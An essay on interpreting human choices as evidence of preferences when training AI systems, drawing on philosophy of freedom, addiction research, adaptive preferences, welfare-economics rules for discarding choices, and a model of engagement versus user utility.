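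Taylor's last step bears most directly on preference learning. A man who can recognise that some of his desires are bad for his purposes may have others that he has failed to recognise. He may sincerely believe that he finds public life vulgar when he is actually afraid of speaking. Taylor asks how a person could never be wrong about what he wants, "unless there is nothing to be right or wrong about". Fear and spite involve a view of their object, for example that an audience is dangerous or that a friend deserves to suffer, and such a view can be mistaken in a way that a taste for strawberries cannot. Taylor concludes that individuals are not the final authority on whether their desires make them free.

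Askland objects that Taylor blurs political and personal freedom. On Taylor's account, we would have to examine voters' self-deceptions to judge how much their right to vote is worth. A theory of political freedom could instead leave irrational fears to a separate theory of personal freedom. This division is reasonable, but it does not help developers, who need to interpret people's choices rather than determine their rights.

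*O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?* raises a more worrying objection, that Taylor's account leads straight back to the problems Berlin raised. If I can be wrong about what I want, someone else can claim to be right about it. But the fact that a person sometimes misreads her desires does not show that a government or a developer reads them any better. Taylor himself denied that officials could have a reliable method for doing so, since people differ in what fulfils them. *Internal Freedom* (1998) develops a similar view, on which each person's autonomy depends on her own value commitments, whether or not anyone shares them. The frightened speaker's fear hinders him because he wants the career, and it would hardly matter if he didn't.

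### Hindered by a desire that is one's own

Taylor says that people consider such desires "not really ours", and Frankfurt describes the unwilling addict in the same way. Garnett (2017) argues in *Agency and Inner Freedom* that this is the wrong way to explain a loss of inner freedom. His example is Jane, who desperately wants to stop drinking but always gives in to the urge.

An ordinary desire does not constrain the person who has it. If I stay in a room because I am enjoying a book, my desire to read does not prevent me from leaving. Philosophers therefore say that Jane's urge constrains her because it is alien to her, and that the true Jane wants to stay sober. Garnett replies that this does not explain how Jane could be constrained by her own desire, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. If "Jane" means the whole person, the urge is one of her motives and constrains her no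 more than my desire to read constrains me. If "Jane" means only the part that wants to stay sober, the urge is something outside her that is in her way, as a locked door would be.

If we called the urge only partly Jane's, perhaps 20%, we would still have to say how foreign a desire must be before it counts as a constraint, and that would divide her in two again. We also cannot explain her failure to govern herself by saying that her true self is not in charge, because the failure is hers only if the urge is too. Garnett compares her to a city whose fishermen keep breaking its treaties by fishing in foreign waters. The city has failed to govern itself only if the fishermen belong to it and are not outsiders it failed to control.

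He does not conclude that Jane is free. Other features of her urge, such as its abnormal strength or its failure to respond to reasons, might explain why it constrains her, and it can have those features while being fully hers. When the problem is outside control, he looks at the desire's history. If you hypnotise me into wanting a lemon, you are the outside force, and you control me because the desire you control is mine.

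If Garnett is right, a developer can set aside whether Nora's desire for the chatbot is truly hers, which is one of the hardest questions about her. It would be more useful to ask whether her use changes when her reasons change, and whether somebody deliberately produced the desire. Both are hard to find out, but they concern events outside her head as well as inside it. A follower of Frankfurt could still say that Nora's attitude to her desire matters, because an urge that conflicts with nothing else she wants does not hold her back. *Internal impediments* (2013) similarly says in its abstract that a desire is an impediment only when it conflicts with another motive, whereas other impediments need only the potential to get in the way.

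### Three people who decline the same invitation

Suppose an AI assistant manages people's calendars and learns from which invitations they accept and decline. Omar, Priya and Leo are invited to a friend's party on Friday, and all three decline.

Omar stays in to gamble online, even though he has been trying to give it up and thinks the party would be a much better way to spend the evening. The desire he acts on is itself the hindrance. His choice shows that his urge to gamble was stronger than his wish to go, so it is good evidence of what he will do next Friday but poor evidence of what he would like the assistant to help him do.

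Priya has a phobia of crowds. When she thinks of the party, she imagines being trapped there, and a film at home seems delightful by comparison. Her choice to stay in shows a real preference, though the phobia produced it. An assistant that nagged her into going would probably give her a miserable evening. But her choice does not show that she would stay in if she got over the phobia, or that she dislikes her friends.

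Leo wants to go to a party. He has bought a present and put on his coat, but he panics at the door and cancels. The panic kept him from acting on his desire but didn't change it. His cancellation is therefore almost no evidence of whether he would rather go or stay home, while his buying the present is much better evidence.

If the developers treat the three refusals alike, the assistant will learn to show all three people fewer invitations. That might suit Priya for now, but it would take away one of Omar's alternatives to gambling, and Leo would see fewer invitations because of a plain mistake about him.

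We can tell the cases apart by imagining that each person is treated successfully. Omar would lose the desire he acted on. Priya would see the party differently and might begin to want to go. Leo would still want the same thing, but would now do it. Developers can seldom run that experiment, but they may have some of the evidence it would provide. Leo accepted the invitation two weeks ago and cancelled ten minutes before he was due to arrive. People who dislike parties don't usually do that.

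One case can also turn into another. After a dozen Fridays like this, Leo may tell himself that parties are dull and eventually believe it. His panic will then have produced a preference for staying in, and he will stop accepting invitations that he later has to cancel.

### Fear and threats

A choice can be evidence of a preference even when the person made it out of fear. Someone who stays at home because the roads are icy fears a real danger, and she will go out if she hears that the ice has melted. A user with chest pain may be reasonably afraid, and so prefer the chatbot answer that tells her to call an ambulance. Priya's fear is different because it does not respond to what she knows about the danger. She can know that the party is twenty friends in a large garden with an open gate and still be terrified of it.

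Choices made under threat are harder to interpret. When a woman hands her purse to an armed robber, her fear is reasonable, and her choice shows that she would rather lose the purse than be shot. It would be a mistake to infer that she wants to give her purse to strangers, or that she would hand it over without the threat.

The same error is easier to make with ratings. Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they approve of the AI system that sets their shifts. Their manager can see each person's answer, and 95 approve. Only 40 would approve in an anonymous survey. If we treat approving and disapproving as two options in the Bradley–Terry model, approval scores ln(95/5), or about 2.9, higher than disapproval in the signed answers, but would score about 0.4 lower in the anonymous ones. A reward model trained on the signed answers would be quite accurate about what employees say in front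 of their manager, but wrong about which answer most of them would give anonymously. We couldn't tell from the signed answers how much of the 2.9 is due to the manager.

Berlin reserved the word "coercion" for deliberate interference by other people, which covers the robber but not the ice. In both cases, though, the choice is good evidence only about what the person prefers when the danger is present. Threats call for extra care because, if developers count giving in as a preference, the person who made the threat appears in the data as someone who gave people what they wanted.

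In his dissertation, *Freedom*, Brixel (2020) criticises philosophers who look for a defect inside the victim of a threat, such as an impaired ability to set her own goals. There may be nothing wrong with her mind, but she fails his test because she isn't doing something for its own sake. Many people in paid work fail it too. One of his examples is Phil, a spot-welder whom the journalist Studs Terkel interviewed in the early 1970s. Phil pressed the button on his welding gun 12,288 times a shift and said he could find better places to work, but not for the same money.

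Phil may not be unfree in the same sense as someone facing a gun, since he could refuse the job without anyone making him worse off than he was before the offer. Either way, the fact that he works his shifts is no sign that he enjoys the work, and the same is true of the contractors who submit ratings.

### Whether addiction is compulsion

Garnett rightly warns that Jane is an oversimplified figment of the philosophical imagination. The addicts in philosophers' examples cannot resist the drug whatever happens. If real addiction were like that, buying the drug would be as involuntary as a sneeze, and it would show nothing about how the person ranks the drug against anything else.

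Some scientists have described addiction in similar terms. Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued in *Addiction Is a Brain Disease, and It Matters* (1997) that drug use begins voluntarily but that prolonged use changes the brain and makes drug-seeking compulsive. The psychologist Gene Heyman disagreed in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). His main argument was that people with addictions respond to incentives.

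There is good evidence that addicted people's drug use responds to incentives and surroundings. In a 1994 trial, the psychologist Stephen Higgins and his colleagues gave counselling to 40 adults who were dependent on cocaine. Half of them also received vouchers for goods whenever a urine test showed no cocaine use. Three quarters of the voucher group completed the 24-week treatment, compared with 40% of the others, and their longest period without cocaine averaged nearly 12 weeks, compared with 6. In laboratory studies by the neuroscientist Carl Hart, regular crack users often chose a few dollars over a dose of the drug, especially when the dose was small. A change of surroundings can have an even larger effect. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam, and found that only about 12% became addicted again within three years of returning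 home.

These findings count heavily against the idea that addicted people cannot do otherwise, since a voucher could not stop something involuntary like an epileptic seizure. But the findings do not show that addicted people are simply doing what they most prefer. The patients in the cocaine trial had come for treatment, so most of them presumably wanted to stop already, and many had strong reasons to, such as their health or their children. Modest vouchers still made a difference, though a quarter of the patients who received them dropped out. A person whose drug use responds to a small reward this week, but not to the prospect of losing her family, responds to reasons very unevenly.

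Heyman himself does not think that addicts are content. In his view, they choose what is better at each moment, and the series of choices leaves them worse off than they would have been if they had chosen between whole ways of life. Both sides can therefore accept a modest reading of the evidence. When someone takes the drug, her choice shows that it beat whatever else was on offer at that moment, so it is informative about her craving and her alternatives. It is weak evidence that she prefers a life with the drug to a life without it. (Economists have built formal models on both sides of this dispute, which belong with their rules for setting choices aside.)

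The cocaine results don't apply directly to apps, where the rewards and the downsides of stopping are different. But they suggest asking whether a small, immediate alternative would be enough to draw Omar or Nora away. If it would, their usual choice is better evidence of how little else was available than of how much they value gambling or the chatbot.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

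In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to raise a problem for measuring how well off people are by whether they get what they want. By that measure, a fox who no longer wants the grapes loses nothing by not having them. But his desire changed only because of an external obstacle, the height of the vine, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping the grapes out of reach.

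Elster distinguished adaptive preferences, like the fox's, from preferences that change through deliberate effort or experience. A Stoic trains herself to want less, whereas the fox's preference changes without his intending it. A woman who moves to a city and comes to prefer it will usually still prefer it after she moves back to the country, because she now knows what both are like. An adaptive preference tends to switch back when the options change, so the fox would probably think the grapes looked sweet if the vine were lower.

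According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contented slaves, such as Brixel's Stoic, raise a related difficulty for theories of freedom. Berlin compared becoming free by giving up desires to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off.

Amartya Sen argued that the problem is widespread among people who have been deprived for a long time, since they may adjust their hopes to what seems possible and take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were a particularly deprived group in that society, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had grown used to their condition and did not expect anything better, not because they were healthier.

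In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They apparently did not think of their situation as wrong or unhealthy until a government programme taught them about it. Nussbaum concludes that governments should judge how women are doing by what they are able to do and be, including whether they can live in good health and move about safely, rather than by asking how satisfied they are.

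Serene Khader accepts that some preferences formed in bad conditions deserve scrutiny, but objects to treating the people who have them as lacking autonomy. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) points out that a woman may put up with one deprivation to protect something else she values. If she eats last because her husband will otherwise refuse to pay for their daughter's schooling, she still knows that food is good for her. Khader argues that outsiders should judge such a preference by whether it is consistent with basic flourishing and whether it would probably change in better conditions, and that they should find this out by talking to the woman.

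Donald Bruckner makes a more general defence in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). People adapt their preferences to their options all the time, and it is often sensible. Someone who will never be good enough to play the violin professionally may come to love teaching it, and it would be strange to discount that love. Bruckner proposes that the preferences worth pursuing are the ones the person herself endorses.

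His proposal works well for the violin teacher, who knows what she gave up. It is less convincing for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who might have endorsed their preferences before the programme because they did not know that the water was making them ill. Khader's approach handles both cases better because it takes into account what would happen in better conditions. But it depends on an idea of flourishing, and people with unusual ideas of a good life may reasonably worry about who defines it.

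Developers can sometimes avoid that argument by changing the options and seeing what people do. Suppose chatbots have always been clumsy in one language, but its speakers give them the same average rating as English speakers do. A developer who compared only the ratings would see nothing to fix, just as someone who compared only the answers of Sen's widows and widowers would have sent the doctors to the men. But if the developer shows those users a fluent answer beside a clumsy one and they overwhelmingly pick the fluent one, the old ratings reflected low expectations. Testing Nora this way would be harder, because if she says after two years of late shifts that she no longer wants friends, the only real test is a job with better hours.

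## Rules from welfare economics for setting choices aside

When people who rated a clumsy chatbot highly switch to a fluent one, developers learn from the switch because the options have changed. Economists have also worked out what to infer when people choose differently even though their options are the same.

A hypothetical company sells access to an AI model on two plans. Customers can cancel the monthly plan whenever they like, but it costs more than the annual plan, which locks them in. Dana chooses the monthly plan when the page lists it first, and again when it is listed second. On another visit, a clock beside the annual price counts down from sixty seconds, and she buys the annual plan before it reaches zero. Nothing happens at zero, and the price is the same the next day.

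### Options and circumstances

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2009), Bernheim and Rangel set out a rule for cases like Dana's. They divide a choice situation into a set of options and "ancillary conditions", circumstances that may affect the choice but should not matter when judging what is best for the chooser. Typical examples are the order of the options, which one is the default, and when the person decides.

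They decide whether a feature belongs to an option or to the circumstances by asking whether it would stay the same if someone else made the decision for the person. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The pressure of a countdown belongs to the circumstances, because it falls on whoever is choosing and Dana would escape it if a friend chose for her. A real deadline would be different, because she would lose the discount by waiting and the clock would give her accurate information about her options.

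The rule itself is short. Write x P* y for "x is unambiguously chosen over y". Then

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is also available

where "never" covers every situation that the analyst has decided to rely on. Dana chose the annual plan once, under the timer, so neither plan is unambiguously chosen over the other and the rule gives no ranking. If we remove the timer data, the monthly plan wins outright. Removing situations can never erase a ranking, since it only takes away possible exceptions.

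A reward model would handle the same data by counting choices. If a thousand people like Dana each saw one of the three pages, in equal numbers, two thirds would choose the monthly plan, and the Bradley–Terry model would score it ln(2), or about 0.69, above the annual one. But if the company ran the timer on four pages out of five, 80% would choose the annual plan, and the model would put that plan ahead by about 1.39, even though the customers were the same. Bernheim and Rangel consider following the more common choice and find two problems. Anyone can change the count by adding situations, and a rare situation may be the one where people choose best, such as the only page that explains the cancellation terms properly.

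Their rule also cannot produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a is unambiguously chosen over b, b over c, and c over a. Someone offered all three could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But she chooses something, so the cycle is impossible. The proof requires knowing what she would choose from all three, and Bernheim and Rangel note that the guarantee fails for data consisting only of choices between two options, the form most preference data take.

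This caution often leaves options unranked. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a man chooses strawberry jam over any other single flavour, and over taking nothing, but leaves with nothing when a shop offers him thirty flavours. Taking nothing might be best for him because he chose it from the full range, or strawberry might be best because he chose it whenever the decision was manageable. Bernheim and Rangel accept both as possible. They prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without overruling a choice, so anyone who wants a fuller ranking has to disregard some choices.

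### What justifies removing a choice

Their main proposal is to set aside choices made when the person misperceives the options, for example because she overlooked one, forgot a relevant fact or predicted the consequences wrongly. They want the evidence of misperception to come from outside the choices. In their example, a man picks x when someone describes the alternatives aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we will go by his choice of x. A brain scan that revealed damage to his visual processing would justify the same conclusion.

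A one-question quiz might be enough to test whether Dana understood her options. The company could ask buyers what happens to the annual price when the clock runs out. Those who say it goes up wrongly believed they were choosing between a discount now and no discount later. Bernheim and Rangel accept a failed test of knowledge, or a person's own statement that she misunderstood something, as grounds for treating a situation as suspect. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. By this definition, Dana was wrong about her options, though buying the annual plan was sensible given what she believed.

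Other buyers may answer the quiz correctly and still buy in a hurry because a ticking clock makes it hard to think. Without clear evidence of an error, analysts can provisionally label the situation suspect and report how their conclusions change when they include the choices made in it.

This criterion covers less than the philosophers' lists of internal hindrances. If a rater mistook flattery for an honest assessment of her business plan, she misperceived her options and her choice could be set aside, but not if she recognised the flattery and enjoyed it. Leo, who panics on his way to the party, doesn't misperceive his options either, because he knows exactly what he is missing. However, a footnote in the paper extends the idea to impairments that prevent people from doing what they want to do.

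When nearly all of a person's choices may be suspect, as in advanced dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose judgment works normally. They make an exception for people with paralysing anxiety attacks, because the attacks are unpleasant as well as disruptive. The right substitute is what a person of sound judgment would choose if she felt the same distress. If developers replaced Priya's refusal with the acceptance of someone who likes crowds, they would send her to a party she would hate.

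Asking Dana which of her own choices she stands by does not avoid these problems because, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, her answer is just another choice, made in its own circumstances. To let it overrule the others, we would need a reason to trust it more, and if that reason is a further choice about choices, we would need a reason to trust that one too. Watson objected to Frankfurt's levels of desire in much the same way. Asking Dana may still be useful, but the authority of her answer must come from something other than its being about her choices, such as her having had time and accurate information.

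### A model of mistaken drug use

Bernheim and Rangel had already applied this approach to addiction. At the time, many economists accepted Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 argument that people with addictions weigh the pleasures and drawbacks over time and decide that using the drug is worth it. On that theory, buying heroin is as good evidence of a person's preferences as buying bread.

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) assumes that addicted people frequently use the drug by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that they know this about themselves and try to manage it. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) explains the model without mathematics. At any moment a person is in a "cold" mode, in which he picks what he most prefers, or a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug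 regardless of his preferences. His chance of entering the hot mode depends on his past use, on luck and on how he lives, since a night in a bar exposes him to more cues than a night at home.

The evidence for the hot mode comes partly from experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When researchers repeatedly gave monkeys a signal and then a reward, the monkeys' dopamine system gradually stopped responding to the reward and began responding to the signal, in proportion to the reward's size, so in effect it was forecasting pleasure. Addictive drugs stimulate this system directly, so it learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug provides. The person then wants the drug far more than he likes it.

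If that is right, choices made in the presence of cues rest on bad information, and choices made away from them deserve more trust. Some people check themselves into locked clinics because they expect cravings, and others take a medicine that makes alcohol sickening. Neither choice makes much sense if they drink only when they judge it worthwhile. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months.

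The model also explains why people's responses to price do not show whether addiction is compulsive. In a simulation of a drug like heroin, a 1% price rise cut consumption by 0.97%, even though people in the hot mode ignored the price. They responded to it in the cold mode, for instance by avoiding places where they might be tempted.

Sales records don't show whether a buyer was in the hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel admit that consumption data alone cannot show how often people make mistakes, because a critic can always insist that people prefer whatever they choose. They suggest comparing people's intentions with what they do soon afterwards, for example by measuring how many smokers who resolve to quit are smoking again within a week. A developer could make that comparison for Omar's gambling. But the neuroscience concerns substances that act directly on the brain, so the developer would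 need separate evidence that a betting site distorts his forecasts in the same way.

### Learning from people the framing did not move

Companies seldom see the same person choose under every framing. Most customers like Dana buy a plan once, so nobody knows what they would have done without the clock. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much one can learn from one choice per person.

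They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. When they have to opt out, 65% do. The 40% who opted in went against the default, so they would presumably have allowed it under the other policy too. The 35% who opted out would likewise have refused under either. If the company assigned customers to the two policies at random, both figures apply to all its customers, and 75% would choose the same way regardless of the default. Among those consistent customers, the share who prefer to allow it is

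0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

Besides random assignment, the calculation needs three assumptions. The framing must not change which option people actually prefer. It must shift all the choices it affects toward the same option. And people who would choose the same option under both framings must prefer that option.

The last assumption fails if an influence is present in every framing. Suppose developers swap the positions of the flattering and frank answers to the business-plan question, and 70 out of 100 raters pick the flattering answer in both positions. Developers using this method would classify those 70 as consistent and conclude that they prefer flattery. But if praise sways raters whichever side of the screen it is on, swapping sides will not reveal its influence. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this limit with the example of people who are impatient whatever the default is.

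That leaves the 25% of customers who would follow the default. Depending on their preferences, between 40% and 65% of all customers want to share data. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how their preferences compare with everyone else's. The simplest is that they are the same, which gives 53% overall. But people with a lot at stake are more likely to make the effort to change a default. If customers who value privacy feel more strongly than customers who like relevant advertisements, they will be overrepresented in the consistent group. In data on company pensions, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for enrolling, so the simplest assumption can be badly wrong. To account for such differences, researchers can compare people with similar education or experience, or vary how distracted people are, for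 example by having some memorise a ten-digit number first.

The assumption that everyone moves in the same direction matters even more. Some customers may distrust a company's default and choose the opposite. If any number of customers might do this, the share who prefer to allow data use could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

Suppose 30% of customers buy the annual plan without a timer and 60% buy it with one. Discarding the timer data gives a preference share of 30%, but only if people choose what they prefer when there is no timer. Some may want the annual plan but never get round to buying it. Goldin and Reck's method doesn't assume that choices on either page always match preferences. It implies that 43% of the customers who would choose the same plan on both pages prefer the annual plan, and that the share among all customers is between 30% and 60%. If a developer has good evidence that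 the timer misleads people and no reason to doubt the other page, discarding the timer data is better. Without such evidence, reporting the wider range is more honest.

### Conditions on the person

Other proposals put conditions on the person's preferences rather than on the situation. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that being well off means getting what one prefers. He holds that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them only when those people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT were judging on other people's behalf, so their rankings fail the first condition.

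The economist John Harsanyi argued in a 1977 essay that social policy should follow people's true preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Dana's true preference is then whatever she would choose if she knew the price was not going to change and had time to think. Ideal-adviser theories, which belong with reflective judgment, develop a similar idea.

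Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but for a moral reason. He held that concern for a person does not oblige anyone to help him hurt others. If a user gives five stars to an assistant that helped him humiliate a colleague, he may know what he wants, and the rating may be good evidence of it, but Harsanyi would still exclude that preference.

Robert Goodin's essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision, rather than relying only on limits on the outcome, such as individual rights. He argues in part that people have preferences about which of their own preferences should count. A developer can likewise leave malicious ratings out of the training data, or train on them and forbid the system to act on malicious requests. A prohibition is easier for outsiders to inspect, but the ratings can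 still influence any behavior the prohibition doesn't cover.

### The case for keeping to choices

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject the idea of setting choices aside. They argue that economics exists to explain and predict choices, and that brain scans can't refute its models because the models make no claims about the brain. When economists say that a policy makes someone better off, they mean that she would choose it. An economist who decides which of her choices express her true interests is acting as a therapist, a role for which economics has no special competence, and will probably end up promoting his own values as if they were hers.

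Gul and Pesendorfer also deny that puzzling behaviour has to be a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to London who step in front of traffic because they look left instead of right, although they know that cars there drive on the other side. Nobody thinks these visitors want to be run over. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that a strategy such as crossing only when no car is coming may not be available to a tourist with a lifelong habit of looking left, so he is doing the best he can with the strategies he has.

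Their own theory of temptation, published in 2001, gives a more impressive demonstration. It assigns a value to a whole menu of options A:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y range over the options on the menu, u measures how good an option is apart from temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose sleep has u = 5 and v = 0 for Nora, and the chatbot has u = 3 and v = 4. With the app on her phone, u + v is 5 for sleep and 7 for chatting, so she chats. Subtracting the strongest temptation, 4, leaves the menu worth only 3 to her. If she deletes the app, only sleep remains and the menu is worth 5. The theory therefore predicts that she will use the app at night and delete it during the day, and neither choice counts as a mistake under it.

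Inferring a preference from a choice always requires some view of what the person believed. Hausman's best-known counterexample to inferring preferences from choices alone is Romeo, who chooses to die because he believes Juliet is dead. His choice does not show that he prefers death to a life with her. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes the traditional method as observing choices "under the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality", which is itself an assumption about the chooser's mind.

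Bernheim and Rangel also say that the London tourist is wrong about what he can do, not about what he wants. We need evidence beyond the fact that he looked left to know that looking right was unavailable to him. Respect for choice does not settle Dana's case, since she chose each plan at least once.

Gul and Pesendorfer are right that before calling a choice a mistake, an analyst should look for other choices that explain it, and Nora's deletion of the app is the kind they have in mind. Their warning about analysts' values is also sound. But an economist who only wants to predict sales can decline to say what is good for Dana, whereas a developer who trains an assistant to recommend plans has to take some position, even if it is to count every choice equally.

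### An error-free agent inside the person

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a different objection. They argue that economists who try to remove people's errors and recover their true preferences picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell of habits, moods and limited attention. The economists simply assume that this inner agent, which has no psychology of its own, already has consistent preferences.

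In a 1990 experiment, students who were choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned it would not sell for less than a median of $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it is unclear which price is the mistake. In another experiment, workers ordered a free snack for the following week. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they ordered in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than if they ordered after lunch. They knew what the snacks were in both cases, so the difference can't be explained by a misunderstanding of the options.

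Economists often say that a person's true preference is the one they would have with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and his co-authors imagine someone with all these powers but otherwise ordinary human psychology, walking past a cafeteria counter. A cake at the front might make him want cake, whereas if fruit had been there, he would have wanted fruit. Neither desire comes from an error of logic or fact, so better reasoning would not make his preferences independent of the display.

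Hausman replies that estimating what people would prefer without certain distortions does not require believing in an inner agent. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and his co-authors accept that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a more developed answer. It distinguishes procedural from structural rationality and argues that the structural kind, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, can make sense of purified preferences without an inner agent. This is a convincing reply to the charge of bad psychology. We can say that a person's prices for a mug ought to agree without supposing that some part of her already has the correct price. But we cannot use that requirement to choose between $3.12 and $7.12.

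The objection's success therefore depends on whether the person made a mistake that others can check. Infante and his co-authors allow that households which pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making a mistake, because which tariff is cheaper is not a matter of opinion. Dana's belief that the price was about to rise is false in the same way, so removing her choice does not require assuming an inner agent. Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule does not require one either, because it leaves conflicting choices unranked. The snack orders involve no such mistake, and neither do Nora's nights with the chatbot if she knows exactly how much sleep she loses. Nora wants different things when she is tired and when she is rested, and a developer who discards the choices she makes in one state needs a reason to trust those she makes in the other. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar point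 about plans that people abandon. One might trust the earlier choice because it escapes temptation, or the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close, and the choices alone are not enough to decide between them.

Sugden's own solution is to stop measuring welfare. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which asks what individuals could agree to. In practice, Sugden favours giving people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. A cafeteria can do this by offering both cake and fruit. The approach helps less with a single chatbot reply, which will be either flattering or frank, although a developer can let users choose which kind they get.

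### Who gets to call it a mistake

All these rules for setting choices aside can be criticized as paternalistic, because they let someone else decide that a person's choice doesn't show what she wants. Infante and his co-authors compare a policy-maker to a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate, and the parent overrules her for her own good. When a policy-maker calls an adult's choice a mistake, the same kind of interference sounds like help with something she was already trying to do.

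Bernheim and Rangel give a disturbing example that counts against their own approach. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, mainly because it departed from a perceived norm, not because of any fault found in how gay people made decisions. If analysts may set aside choices that conflict with "true" interests, they can condemn almost any way of life. This is a strong reason to require evidence of a specific failure, such as a false belief about the price, before setting a choice aside, and never to treat disapproval of the choice as sufficient grounds.

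A defender can add that leaving a choice out of a dataset does not stop anyone from making it, so Dana can still buy the annual plan. Hausman makes a similar distinction. He supports using purified preferences to measure welfare but has serious doubts about using them to steer people. The distinction is less clear for a trained system, because the data determine what it recommends. If the developer removes the timer purchases and the assistant then stops mentioning the annual plan, customers who would have been happy to save the money may never hear of it.

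Removing choices can also affect some people more than others. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learns from conference reviewers, including a professor with a light teaching load and a postdoctoral researcher who works sixty hours a week and writes her reviews at midnight. The slides list fatigue and manipulation among the conditions that can justify overriding a preference, provided that developers explain the override, document the harm and allow appeals. But a filter that dropped every review written late at night would remove most of the postdoc's reviews and keep the professor's, so the assistant would learn to write reviews like his.

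## What engagement data reveal when people use a product more than they want to

Economists' rules for disregarding certain choices as evidence of preferences work best when the data include some of the circumstances, such as a countdown on the page or the hour when a reviewer wrote. Engagement data often show only that a person kept using the product. Suppose Nora's companion chatbot sends her four messages on Monday before she closes the app, and two on Tuesday. A developer who treats continued use as a sign of preference will conclude that Monday's conversation was better and try to produce more like it.

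Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model to find out when engagement is a poor guide to what users want. In the model, a platform's owners want only to make users happy, but they can observe only what users do. They are like a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away.

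### A person who decides in two ways

In the model, a person goes through a stream of items, such as posts, videos or a chatbot's messages. With probability p, an item appeals to the person's impulsive side, and they go on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise their reflective side decides. The reflective side gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W if the person spent it on something else.

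A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. The person may then carry on impulsively for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to the reflective side and still use up time worth W each. Adding the two parts gives the averages:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

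session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the person foresees this and never opens the app, so both averages are zero.

Suppose each message is worth 2 to Nora, her time is worth 1 per message, and q is 0.5, so that she wants two messages on average. If p is 0, she gets two messages and a utility of 2. If the developer makes the messages harder to leave and p rises to 0.5, she gets three messages and a utility of 1. At p = 2/3, she gets four messages and a utility of 0. If p is any higher, she expects to lose by opening the app, so she stays away.

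A developer who tracked only session length would see it climb from 2 to 4 and then drop suddenly to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's utility reaches zero. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Even if Nora enjoys the two extra messages, they are still a pure loss in the formula. Infante and his co-authors would ask what gives the reflective side this authority, and Watson's point about upbringing applies too. The formulas show what follows from assuming that the reflective side is right about her evenings, but that assumption needs a separate argument.

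### Different evenings with the same log

A longer session can also mean that Nora's interest lasted longer. The table changes only p and q, keeping v at 2 and W at 1.

| p (carrying on by impulse) | q (still wanting more) | Average session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 4 | 4 |

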